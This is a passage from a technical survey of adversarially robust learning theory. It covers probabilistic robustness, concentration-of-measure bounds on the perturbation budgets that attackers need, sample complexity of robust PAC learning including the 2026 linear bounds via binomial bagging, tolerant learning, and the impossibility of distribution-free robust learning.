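Under the definitions so far, one harmful x' in the ball is enough to make x a failure. Robey and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called *probabilistic robustness*. They choose a probability distribution over the ball, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. The classifier fails at x only if a random perturbation fools it with probability above ρ, so the risk is

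Pr[ Pr[h(x') ≠ c(x)] > ρ ],

where the inner probability is over the random x' and the outer one over x. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must withstand 99 per cent of perturbations. If exactly one of the 2.7 × 10^23 strings in a ball fools h, the worst-case definition counts x as a failure, and this one does not. Raman and colleagues describe the corresponding attacker as lazy, because it draws one perturbation at random and uses it.

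*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses a version without the threshold, taken from 2018 work by Webb and colleagues. This version measures the probability that the classifier resists a random perturbation. If the classifier resists 98 per cent of the perturbations of an input, that input scores 0.98 on this measure but counts as a complete failure at ρ = 0.01.

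Random perturbations are much weaker than chosen ones when inputs have many dimensions. In an l2 ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the worst perturbation moves the input 1 unit towards the classifier's decision boundary. A random perturbation spreads its movement over all 10,000 dimensions, and 99 per cent of random perturbations move the input less than 0.024 towards a flat boundary. Robey and colleagues analysed a problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the budget is smaller than the distance from a cloud's centre to the midpoint between the two centres. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the best linear classifier's probabilistic risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. At ρ = 0, the excess does not shrink as n grows.

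They also showed that a tolerance can reduce the number of training examples needed. Robey (2024) states this formally in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. For any constant ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, some hypothesis class requires on the order of log(1/ρ₀)/ε² examples to learn at ρ = 0, but only on the order of 1/ε² when the tolerance is ρ₀ or more, the same order as with no attacker. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20. The result proves only that such classes exist, and each is built for a particular ρ₀.

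But Raman and colleagues proved that for every tolerance ρ below 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn to this standard, however many examples it has. The proof takes m points whose balls do not overlap and defines one hypothesis for each subset of them. In each ball, all the hypotheses err on the same region, which has probability exactly ρ, the most the tolerance permits. The hypothesis for a given subset also errs on a small private region in the ball of each point in that subset, which puts it over the limit there. The hypotheses therefore produce every possible pattern of failures on the m points, but because no two of them share a private region, the class cannot shatter even two inputs.

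Proper learning becomes possible again if the learner has an easier target. Raman and colleagues judge the learner at tolerance ρ but compare it with the best hypothesis in the class at a stricter tolerance ρ*, much as other work compares a learner with the best hypothesis against a larger perturbation set. Any class of finite VC dimension d is then properly learnable from a number of examples of order

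(d/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The proof replaces the sharp threshold with a score that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the fraction of harmful perturbations goes from ρ* to ρ. A small change in that fraction can no longer turn a success into a failure, so a finite sample estimates the score accurately for all hypotheses at once. The sample bound is large when the two tolerances are close. A gap of 0.01 multiplies its d term by 10,000, not counting the extra logarithm.

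Probabilistic robustness gives little protection against an attacker who searches for perturbations that cause errors. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using several methods and tested them with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. PGD is a standard attack that improves a perturbation step by step, and *adversarial training* means training on the perturbed images that PGD produces.

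| Training method | No perturbation | At least 99% of random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The probabilistic method did best against random perturbations and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. On at least 87 per cent of the images, the network withstood 99 per cent of random perturbations, yet PGD found one that fooled it. The share of random perturbations a network withstands is therefore a better measure of robustness to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to deliberate attacks.

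Adversarial training improved both measures compared with ordinary training, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, reports that it often does. Zhang and colleagues improve probabilistic robustness further by starting from adversarial training and giving less weight to the most extreme perturbations.

### The limit for uniformly random bits

Diochnos and colleagues studied error-region risk for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. They proved that for every classifier with a constant error rate, most inputs have a harmful x' close to them, regardless of the concept or the learner.

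Let E be the error region and μ the fraction of all strings in it, which is the ordinary risk. An attacker with budget b succeeds on every string in E or within b flips of it. The adversarial risk is therefore the fraction of all strings in this expanded region. Bounding it from below requires knowing how little a region of a given size can expand.

Harper answered this in 1966 by proving that Hamming balls expand least among regions of the same size. With three bits, the ball of radius 1 around 000 contains four strings: 000, 100, 010 and 001. One flip expands it to seven, everything except 111, but expands the four strings that begin with 0 to all eight. The contrast is much larger in high dimensions. If n = 9,999, the strings with at most 4,999 ones form a ball that contains exactly half of the space, and one flip expands it to only about 50.8 per cent. The strings that begin with 0 are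 also half of the space, and one flip expands them to all of it.

The worst case for the attacker is therefore an error region shaped like a ball. If the ball is centred on the string of all 0s, it contains every string with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n its distribution is close to normal. For the ball to contain 1 per cent of all strings, k must be about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Each flip in the attacker's budget raises k by one. Raising k to the mean takes 2.33 × √n/2 flips, or about 1.17√n, and the expanded ball then contains half of all strings. Another 1.17√n flips raise k equally far above the mean, and the ball then contains 99 per cent of all strings.

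For n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 50. An attacker can raise the error rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent with 117 flips and to 99 per cent with 234. In general, going from ordinary risk μ to adversarial risk t takes about

b = (√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(μ))

flips for large n, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Most regions are not exactly the size of a whole ball, so Diochnos and colleagues work with a ball plus a fraction of the next layer. Nigmatullin's 1967 refinement of Harper's theorem bounds the number of new strings that one flip adds to such a region. They apply it once for each flip in the budget. The bound cannot be improved in general. If c always outputs 0 and h outputs 1 on exactly the strings with at most k ones, the error region is a ball and the attacker does no better than the bound.

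They also give a bound that holds for every n, without the normal approximation. For μ up to 1/2 and t of at least 1/2, the attacker needs at most

√(n·ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n·ln(1/(1 − t))/2)

flips to go from μ to t, and the first term alone is enough to reach 1/2. The next table gives their results for an ordinary risk of 0.01.

| Attacker's goal | Direct calculation for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | Limit for large n | Bound for all n |
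|---|---|---|---|
| Raise risk from 0.01 to 0.99 | about 2.34√n | below 2.34√n | below 3.04√n |
| Raise risk from 0.01 to 0.50 | about 1.17√n | below 1.17√n | below 1.52√n |
| Succeed on every input (average flips) | about 1.17√n | below 1.17√n | below 1.53√n |

The last row bounds robustness. It nearly matches the row above it because, when the error region is a ball, the distance from a random string to the ball has an almost symmetric distribution, so its mean is close to its median. For large n, the bound is −Φ⁻¹(μ)·√n/2 + μ·√(πn/8). The corollary as printed omits the first minus sign, but the figure in the table requires it.

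The number of flips needed grows with n but shrinks as a share of the input. Reaching a risk of one half requires flipping about 12 per cent of the bits when n = 100, 1.2 per cent when n = 10,000 and 0.12 per cent when n = 1,000,000.

Improving the classifier's accuracy helps little. If the learner reduces ordinary risk 10,000-fold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the budget the attacker needs to raise adversarial risk to one half only doubles, from about 1.17√n flips to about 2.38√n.

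This is the most favourable case for the defender, and real error regions can be much easier to reach. Suppose that h errs exactly when the first seven bits are all 1. Its ordinary risk is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, but an attacker can reach the error region from any string with at most seven flips, even if n is a million.

Harper's theorem also applies to the true labels. If c labels half of all strings 1 and half 0, expanding either half by 1.17√n flips covers at least 99 per cent of the space, so at least 98 per cent of strings are within that distance of a string with the opposite true label. Truth proximity therefore fails almost everywhere at this budget, and even a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 0.98.

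### Concentrated spaces

The same thing happens in many other spaces. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, the group replaced Harper's theorem with a more general property, *concentration of measure*. A space with a distance and a probability distribution is concentrated if every region of probability at least 1/2 has almost all of the probability close to it. The *concentration function* α(b) is the largest probability that can remain more than b away from such a region. For n uniform bits, α(b) is about 0.01 at b = 1.17√n.

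Their theorem has two steps. If the ordinary risk μ is greater than α(b₁), a budget of b₁ raises the error-region risk above 1/2. If α(b₂) is also at most γ, a total budget of b₁ + b₂ raises it to at least 1 − γ.

The first step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a budget of b₁ leaves the risk at 1/2 or less. Then the inputs more than b₁ from the error region form a set S of probability at least 1/2. By concentration, the inputs within b₁ of S have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is greater than 1 − μ. Since the error region has probability μ, some point in it must lie within b₁ of S. But every point of S is more than b₁ from the error region, which is a contradiction. For the second step, the error region expanded by b₁ has probability above 1/2, so expanding it by another b₂ leaves out inputs of total probability at most α(b₂).

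The consequences are strongest for *normal Lévy families*, which are sequences of spaces of growing dimension n where α(b) is at most k₁·e^(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. Distances are scaled so that typical pairs of points are about 1 apart. The attacker then needs perturbations of order 1/√n, or order √n if Hamming distance is a plain count of changes. Examples include the surface of a sphere, Gaussian distributions and the solid cube, all with Euclidean distance, and random permutations with Hamming distance.

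Another example is any *product distribution* with Hamming distance. This means that an input consists of n blocks drawn independently, and a block can be a bit, a number or a token. For these distributions, a theorem by Talagrand implies that

b = √(n·ln(1/(μγ)))

changes are enough to raise the risk from μ to 1 − γ. Going from 0.01 to 0.99 takes at most 3.04√n changes, the same as the all-n bound for uniform bits. In a document of 10,000 independently drawn tokens, that would be 304 substitutions. But words in real text depend heavily on their neighbours, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

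The group's proofs also work for prediction-change risk if we replace the error region with the set of inputs that receive a particular label. These results show only that a harmful x' exists, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a version for product distributions in which a polynomial-time attacker can find one.

### Where the bounds stop

The bounds are useful only if h already has some error, but that error can be very small. If h errs on only one 10,000-bit string, an attacker needs 5,000 flips on average to reach it. In a normal Lévy family, the attacker needs only a vanishing share of the typical distance between inputs unless the error shrinks exponentially with n. A PAC learner with a polynomial number of examples usually guarantees only an error of one over some polynomial, which doesn't shrink that fast. With an error of 1/n² and n = 10,000, the attacker reaches a risk of one half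 with about 281 flips.

The bounds also require a concentrated distribution, and dependence between coordinates can destroy concentration. Suppose the data consist of 100 equally likely strings of 10,000 bits, any two of which differ in at least 2,500 positions, and h errs on one of them and nowhere else. The ordinary risk is 0.01, and the error-region risk stays at 0.01 for every budget below 2,500.

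Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their distributions do not cover images or voices, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* leaves open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated. Both papers mention a possible link that Fawzi and colleagues suggested in 2018. Suppose that a smooth function turns Gaussian random vectors into realistic images. The Gaussian vectors are concentrated, so for most images, a small change to the underlying vector would produce an image that is misclassified. Because the function is smooth, the new image would differ only slightly from the original. How far this applies to real photographs depends on how closely such a function can reproduce them and on how smooth it is.

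## Robust PAC learning when the original label is the target

The concentration bounds show how far an attacker must move inputs to exploit a classifier's errors, but not how many examples a learner needs to find a classifier that resists attack about as well as any in its class. When the target is the original label, the worst-case number is within a constant factor of the number needed without an attacker. Two proofs of this appeared in August and September 2026. Until then, the best known bound could be exponential in the VC dimension.

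### The guarantee

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, gave the definition that the 2026 proofs use. The learner knows a class H and a perturbation map U. It receives m independent examples (x, y) from an unknown distribution D over inputs and labels. The *robust risk* of h is its corrupted-instance risk, written for U:

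R_U(h) = Pr[some x' in U(x) has h(x') ≠ y].

A learner robustly PAC learns H with respect to U in the agnostic setting if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size m that works for all distributions. Given m examples from any D, it must output a hypothesis ĥ that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf R_U(h) + ε,

where the infimum is over all h in H. This infimum is the benchmark, the lowest robust risk that members of H can approach against the same attacker. In the realizable setting the benchmark is 0, so the learner must bring its robust risk down to ε. If U(x) contains only x, the definition reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

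A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Suppose that H contains every function on an infinite set of inputs, and that the attacker may replace any input with any other. H then has infinite VC dimension, but an attack on a non-constant hypothesis always succeeds, so one of the two constant functions has the lowest robust risk in H. In the realizable setting, the label of a single example identifies that function.

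### RERM and adversarial training

The obvious strategy is *robust empirical risk minimisation* (RERM), which outputs a hypothesis h in H that can be attacked successfully on the fewest training examples. An attack on (x, y) succeeds if some x' in U(x) has h(x') ≠ y.

Adversarial training is the practical version of RERM. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe it as choosing the network parameters that minimize the largest loss within the budget, averaged over examples. This only approximates RERM, because an attack such as PGD may miss the worst perturbation and the loss is a smooth substitute for counting errors.

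For a finite class, the sample bound from the simple counting argument for ordinary learning also holds for RERM, because a hypothesis with robust risk above ε classifies all m examples correctly under every allowed perturbation with probability below (1 − ε)^m. In the realizable setting, 370 examples are enough for monotone conjunctions over 20 bits at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whatever the perturbation map.

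For an infinite class, ordinary theory replaces the number of hypotheses with the VC dimension d. RERM needs a similar limit on the VC dimension of the hypotheses' failure sets, where a hypothesis's failure set contains the examples on which an attack against it succeeds. This dimension can be arbitrarily larger than d. If no U(x) has more than k members, it is at most about d·log(k), which explains the log(k) in the older sample bound for small perturbation sets. This limit does not apply when U(x) is a ball of real-valued inputs, because the ball has infinitely many members.

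Experiments also show a gap between robustness on training data and on test data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it resisted attack on nearly all the training images. It resisted attack on only 47 per cent of the test images, although it classified about 87 per cent of them correctly when they were unperturbed.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

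Montasser and colleagues proved that there is a hypothesis class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), can fail however many examples it has.

Suppose the learner will see m examples. Choose 3m inputs whose balls do not overlap. For each set of m of these inputs, the class contains one hypothesis, which outputs 0 at one private point in the ball of each input in the set and 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a private point. The class cannot shatter two inputs, because that would require two different hypotheses to output 0 at the same input.

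Let D be uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, all with label 1. One hypothesis has its private points around the other m inputs, so its robust risk is 0. The learner sees at most m of the inputs in D. Any hypothesis it outputs can be attacked at m inputs, and it does best if it has seen none of them. But at least half of the unseen inputs belong to D, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones. On average, at least m/2 of the vulnerable inputs therefore belong to D, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. So for some choice of D, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

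This class defeats proper learners at only one sample size, but a union of such classes, one for each m, defeats them at every sample size. In the union, each hypothesis also outputs 0 at all the inputs chosen for the other classes. Otherwise a proper learner could succeed by picking a hypothesis from another class, which would have no weak points around the inputs in D. The union still has VC dimension 1. The proof by Raman and colleagues for probabilistic robustness has the same structure but uses small regions instead of single points.

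An improper learner can easily handle the class for a given m. No two hypotheses output 0 at the same input, so a majority vote of any three outputs 1 everywhere, and no attack on it succeeds. The constant function 1 is not in the class, so a proper learner cannot output it.

### The 2019 bound and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation map. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample of a certain size, which is of order d. It then combines the results by *boosting*, a method that builds a vote in rounds and gives more weight in each round to the examples that earlier voters got wrong. In the realizable setting it needs a number of examples of order

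(d·d* + log(1/δ)) / ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d* is the *dual VC dimension*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and hypotheses. A set of hypotheses counts as shattered if, for every pattern of 0s and 1s, some input makes those hypotheses output exactly that pattern. The size of the largest such set is d*.

For monotone conjunctions over n bits, d* = n. The n conjunctions with a single variable each output one bit of the input, so every pattern of outputs comes from some input. A set of n + 1 hypotheses has 2^(n+1) possible patterns, but there are only 2^n inputs to produce them. d* equals d for these conjunctions and for linear classifiers. For some other classes, d* is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10, and the 2019 bound is then exponential in d.

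### Linear bounds in 2026

Montasser removed the factor d* in August 2026 with a simpler learner. It picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. In the realizable setting, its robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. Combining this learner with an older reduction gives an agnostic version whose bound is worse by logarithmic factors.

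Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, published a proof in September that gives the best possible rates in both settings. Writing R* for the benchmark, they proved that an improper learner achieves

R_U(ĥ) ≤ R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a universal constant. The number of examples is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. Ordinary PAC learning has lower bounds of the same order. They apply here too, since the attacker who can change nothing is one of the attackers that the theorem covers. In the worst case over distributions and perturbation maps, then, robustness adds at most a constant factor to the number of examples.

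The bound also loosens as the benchmark R* rises above 0. For example, if (d + log(1/δ))/m = 0.0001 and C = 1, the learner comes within 0.0001 of the benchmark when R* = 0, within 0.0011 when R* = 0.01, and within 0.0051 when R* = 0.25.

Voting helps because the attacker must find one x' at which at least half of the voters are wrong, and so cannot tailor the perturbation to the flaws of a single hypothesis. For each x, Montasser's proof fixes the perturbation that the largest share of RERMs would get wrong, averaged over all the samples that the learner might have drawn. This choice does not depend on the sample actually drawn, so replacing each x with its fixed perturbation gives an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. Ordinary theory then shows that few RERMs err on these perturbations.

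### The binomial-bagging proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner uses a method they call *binomial bagging*. In the realizable setting, it runs RERM on every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one, and takes a majority vote of the 2^m results. This is the same as deciding whether to keep each example by a fair coin toss and averaging over all outcomes.

The core of the proof is a bound on the number of *leave-one-out errors*. Example i is a leave-one-out error if an attack succeeds at i against the vote formed from the other m − 1 examples. The claim is that the number of these errors, q, is at most 60d for every sample on which some hypothesis in H resists all attacks, however large m is.

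For each of the q failures, we fix a *witness* z_i, a point in U(x_i) that the vote labels wrongly. h_A denotes the output of RERM on the subset A.

**Many subsets err on many witnesses.** The failed vote was taken over the 2^(m−1) subsets that omit example i. At least half of these, which is a quarter of all 2^m subsets, give a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the witnesses, and it can never be wrong on more than q. If a fraction g of the subsets are wrong on at least q/5 witnesses, the average is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. For this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

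**Many of those subsets give exactly the same errors.** Each h_A has a pattern of length q that records whether it is right or wrong on each witness. For a class of VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma bounds the number M of possible patterns by C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d), which is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. At least 2^m/16 subsets give q/5 or more errors, so at least 2^m/(16M) of them share the same pattern.

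**Few subsets can lead to the same large set of errors.** Some hypothesis in H resists every attack on the sample, so RERM returns a hypothesis h_A that resists every attack on A. If A contains example i, h_A is correct on all of U(x_i), including z_i. So if h_A is wrong at z_i, A must omit example i. All subsets that lead to the same pattern of q/5 or more errors must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m−q/5) such subsets.

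Comparing the two counts gives 2^m/(16M) ≤ 2^(m−q/5). The factor 2^m cancels, which leaves

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d. The left side is larger even for d = 1, where the values are 4,096 and about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. Therefore, q is less than 60d.

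A deleted training example is drawn in the same way as a new test example, so the expected robust risk of the vote on m − 1 examples equals the expected share of leave-one-out errors, which is at most 60d/m. For intervals on the line, where d = 2, about 2,400 examples bring the expected risk down to 5 per cent. The constant 60 comes from a proof written for simplicity, so the true value may be much smaller.

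Even when the expected risk is low, an occasional training sample can produce a predictor with high risk. To get a high-probability guarantee, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, then takes a majority of those votes. If an attack fools the final majority, the same x' fools at least half of the separate votes, so the final risk is at most twice their average risk. A known argument about random sequences shows that this average is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

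In the agnostic setting, RERM may be wrong even on its training examples, so the third step no longer works. A factor of two would also be too large when the benchmark is above 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of voters that output 1 as a score, and use about a third of the sample to choose the threshold above which the classifier outputs 1.

The same counting shows that some classes do have proper robust learners. The *projection number* of a class is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. The learner can output that member instead of the vote, and then needs on the order of (k·d·log(k) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Intervals on the line, counting the empty one, have k = 3. If more than two thirds of the intervals in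 a collection cover each of two points, then more than one third cover both points and everything between them. No point in between can then have more than two thirds of the votes for 0, so a single interval can match the majority wherever fewer than one third disagree with it.

### How many RERM calls a learner needs

Running RERM on 2^m subsets is impossible for all but the smallest samples. A learner can instead run it on random subsets and take a vote of the resulting hypotheses, but this smaller vote has to be close to the full one at every input, because the attacker will look for any input where it is not. Each input can be treated as a function that assigns a label to each hypothesis, and the VC dimension of these functions is d*. By standard VC theory, on the order of d* random voters are enough to estimate the full vote accurately at all inputs at once. Montasser's learner makes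 on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM. The calls do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting in the 2019 learner.

Montasser also proved that some classes require this many calls. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. The theorem applies to learners that do not know the class in advance and can find out about it only through RERM.

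For example, when d = 1 we have d* = 3, so the learner makes two calls and receives two hypotheses, f₁ and f₂. The class contains an input u at which f₁ outputs 0 and every other hypothesis outputs 1. It also contains an input v at which f₂ outputs 1 and every other hypothesis outputs 0. On both inputs f₁ outputs 0 and f₂ outputs 1, so the learner cannot use them to tell u from v. The robust hypothesis is almost certainly neither f₁ nor f₂, so it labels u as 1 and v as 0. The attacker substitutes u when the true label is 1 and v when it is 0, which makes the learner wrong about half the time.

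Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls. A majority vote over the predictors from three calls to a learner that minimises ordinary training error achieves the best possible rate. Robust learning of the worst classes with d = 10 takes on the order of 2,000 calls, although it needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

### Extra cost for particular distributions

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, which may seem to contradict the 2026 theorems. In their model, inputs have n real coordinates and the two classes are Gaussians centred at θ and −θ. The length of θ is about √n, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order n^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an ordinary risk of at most 1 per cent. Against an attacker with a constant l-infinity budget b of up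 to 1/4, on the order of b²√n examples are enough for a robust risk of 1 per cent. With fewer than about b²√n/log(n) examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust risk of nearly 1/2.

The lower bound holds because a small sample reveals little about θ. The best estimate of θ given the sample is small in every coordinate. If every coordinate is below b, the attacker can subtract this estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

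This result compares robust and ordinary learning on one family of distributions, while the PAC bounds cover the worst distribution. Linear classifiers over n coordinates have a VC dimension of about n, so the worst distribution requires on the order of n/ε examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model requires far fewer in both cases. With a million coordinates and b = 1/4, b²√n is about 62, which is far more than the one example ordinary learning needs but far less than a million. Robustness can therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed on easy data without increasing the number needed in the worst case.

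### Competing against a larger budget

Before 2026, one way around the exponential bound was to make the benchmark easier to match. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, pointed out that the exact budget is usually a somewhat arbitrary choice. In *tolerant* learning, the attacker has a budget b, but the learner competes with the best hypothesis against a slightly larger budget (1 + γ)b. If U gives the smaller balls and V the larger ones, the requirement is

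R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf R_V(h) + ε.

In n-dimensional Euclidean space, their agnostic learner needs on the order of n·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε² examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. This number grows linearly with the VC dimension d.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gave a simpler method for the realizable setting. The learner runs RERM once, against the larger budget, then smooths the result by giving each input the label that the hypothesis assigns to most of the ball of radius γb around it. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some x' in U(x), the original hypothesis must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around x'. That ball lies inside V(x), so the errors take up a measurable share of V(x), and a finite set of test points in V(x) can detect them. Smoothing would also remove the private points in the class that defeats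 proper learners, since a single point has no volume.

The number of examples for this method is of order

(d·(log(d) + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

again ignoring logarithmic factors. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and γ = 0.1, the term n·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400. Montasser's bound has no such term and needs no tolerance. The remaining advantage of tolerance is simplicity, since the learner calls RERM once and its output is close to a member of H. It still has to be improper, because Ashtiani and colleagues found classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even with tolerance.

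A small increase in the budget can also make the benchmark useless. Suppose that half the inputs are at 0 on the number line with label 0, and half are at 2.1 with label 1. With b = 1, a classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 1.05 has a robust risk of 0. With γ = 0.1, the larger budget is 1.1, and the balls around the two points overlap between 1.0 and 1.1. Every classifier then has a robust risk of at least 1/2 under V, so the tolerant guarantee is no better than what a constant classifier achieves.

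### What the guarantee leaves out

The sample bounds assume the learner can carry out RERM exactly. If RERM is efficient for a class and a perturbation map, Montasser's theorem gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, but for some problems there may be no fast method. Adversarial training does not fully substitute for RERM, because the third step of the proof requires each hypothesis to be correct on every perturbation of its training examples, while adversarial training shows only that one particular attack found no errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks by binomial bagging, but their theorem does not show that this would work.

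In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed how to build a robust learner without RERM, using any ordinary learner for the class. The number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations allowed per example, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable. The result gives no finite bound for a continuous ball, which contains infinitely many perturbations.

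The guarantee is relative to the best hypothesis in H, so a learner that meets it may still output a poor classifier. Schmidt and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers. Each of the n coordinates is 1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order n^(−1/4). No linear classifier has a small robust risk against an l-infinity budget above 3τ, so more data would not help. A different class of hypotheses does help. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes any perturbation with a budget below 1, and a linear rule learned from a single example then has a robust risk of at most 1 per cent.

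The benchmark can also be poor because the attacker can change the true label. In the earlier example, where c = x1 AND x2 and the attacker can flip one bit, the constant 0 has a lower corrupted-instance risk than c. The constant is not a monotone conjunction, but a conjunction of 20 bits has almost as low a risk. The guarantee therefore favours a hypothesis that almost always outputs 0, even though the class contains c, which classifies every input correctly. Comparing the output with c(x') instead of c(x) would reduce the benchmark to 0, but then no learner can succeed on every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

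## Robust PAC learning when the true label of the perturbed input is the target

Under error-region risk, the true concept c has a risk of 0 at every budget. A learner whose class contains c can therefore aim for a risk near 0 rather than near a benchmark. But a training sample gives true labels only for the inputs it contains, and the attacker may move a test input to a string outside the sample. Gourdeau and colleagues studied how many examples a learner needs in this setting.

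### The definition

Inputs are strings of n bits, and the attacker may flip up to b(n) of them, so the budget can grow with the length of the input. An algorithm *efficiently b-robustly learns* a class of concepts with respect to a family of distributions if a polynomial number of examples, in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, is enough for it to output a hypothesis h with

Pr[ER_b(h, c) < ε] > 1 − δ

for every concept c in the class and every distribution in the family. The probability is over the training sample. The hypothesis may lie outside the class, but it must be possible to evaluate it in polynomial time.

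"Efficiently" refers here to the number of examples. The learner has unlimited computing time, so the impossibility results below do not depend on computational limits.

If the family contains every distribution, learning is *distribution-free*, as in Valiant's original theory.

### Two bits and one flip

Let c₁(x) be the first bit of x and c₂(x) the second. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data and the remaining bits are random. The true concept is either c₁ or c₂, and the attacker can flip one bit.

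Every training example has the same label under both concepts, so the sample contains no information about which one is true. Now take any test input x. If the attacker flips its first bit, the first two bits differ, and c₁ and c₂ disagree on the resulting string x'. Whatever h outputs there, it is wrong about one of them. Each test input therefore counts as a failure against c₁, against c₂ or against both, which gives

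ER₁(h, c₁) + ER₁(h, c₂) ≥ 1.

If a fair coin decides which of the two concepts is true, any learner's expected risk is at least 1/2, however many examples it has. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 for at least one of the two concepts.

Without an attacker, the learner has no difficulty here, since both concepts have an ordinary risk of 0 whichever is true. Under attack, it can do no better than guess between them, and a compromise is worse. For example, the hypothesis "x1 AND x2" outputs 0 on both 10 and 01, so it disagrees with c₁ on 10 and with c₂ on 01. One flip turns any test input into either string, so this hypothesis has an adversarial risk of 1 whichever concept is true.

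### Distribution-free learning is impossible

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that only *trivial* classes are efficiently robustly learnable for all distributions, even at a budget of 1. A class is trivial if, for each n, it contains at most two functions and these differ on every input, as the two constant functions do. A single labelled example identifies the true concept in such a class.

The proof starts by finding a pair of concepts like the two in the example. A non-trivial class contains concepts c₁ and c₂ that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, we must at some point move from a string z where they agree to a neighbour where they disagree. If the data consist only of copies of z, the learner cannot tell the concepts apart from any sample, but flipping one bit of z can make them disagree. The expected risk is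 again at least 1/2 for one of them.

A distribution concentrated on one string is rather artificial, so Gourdeau and colleagues also gave a proof in which every string can occur. They draw the bits independently. Each bit that affects c₁ or c₂ matches the corresponding bit of z except with a small probability q, and the other bits are fair coin tosses. If q shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, a sample of polynomial size will probably contain no example that differs from z in a relevant bit. For instance, if there are 100 relevant bits, q is one in a billion and the learner has a million examples, then all the examples match z on the relevant bits with probability 0.90. Nearly all test inputs also match z on those bits, and flipping one bit of such an input is enough to make c₁ and c₂ disagree. The expected risk is therefore at least 0.45.

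One objection is that these tests are unfair. In her thesis, Gourdeau considers data in which one feature duplicates another. If two bits of a medical record both encode whether the patient smokes, a record in which they differ may not describe any real patient. Its true label is then unclear, and so is why a classifier should have to get it right. She uses this to justify restricting the distributions.

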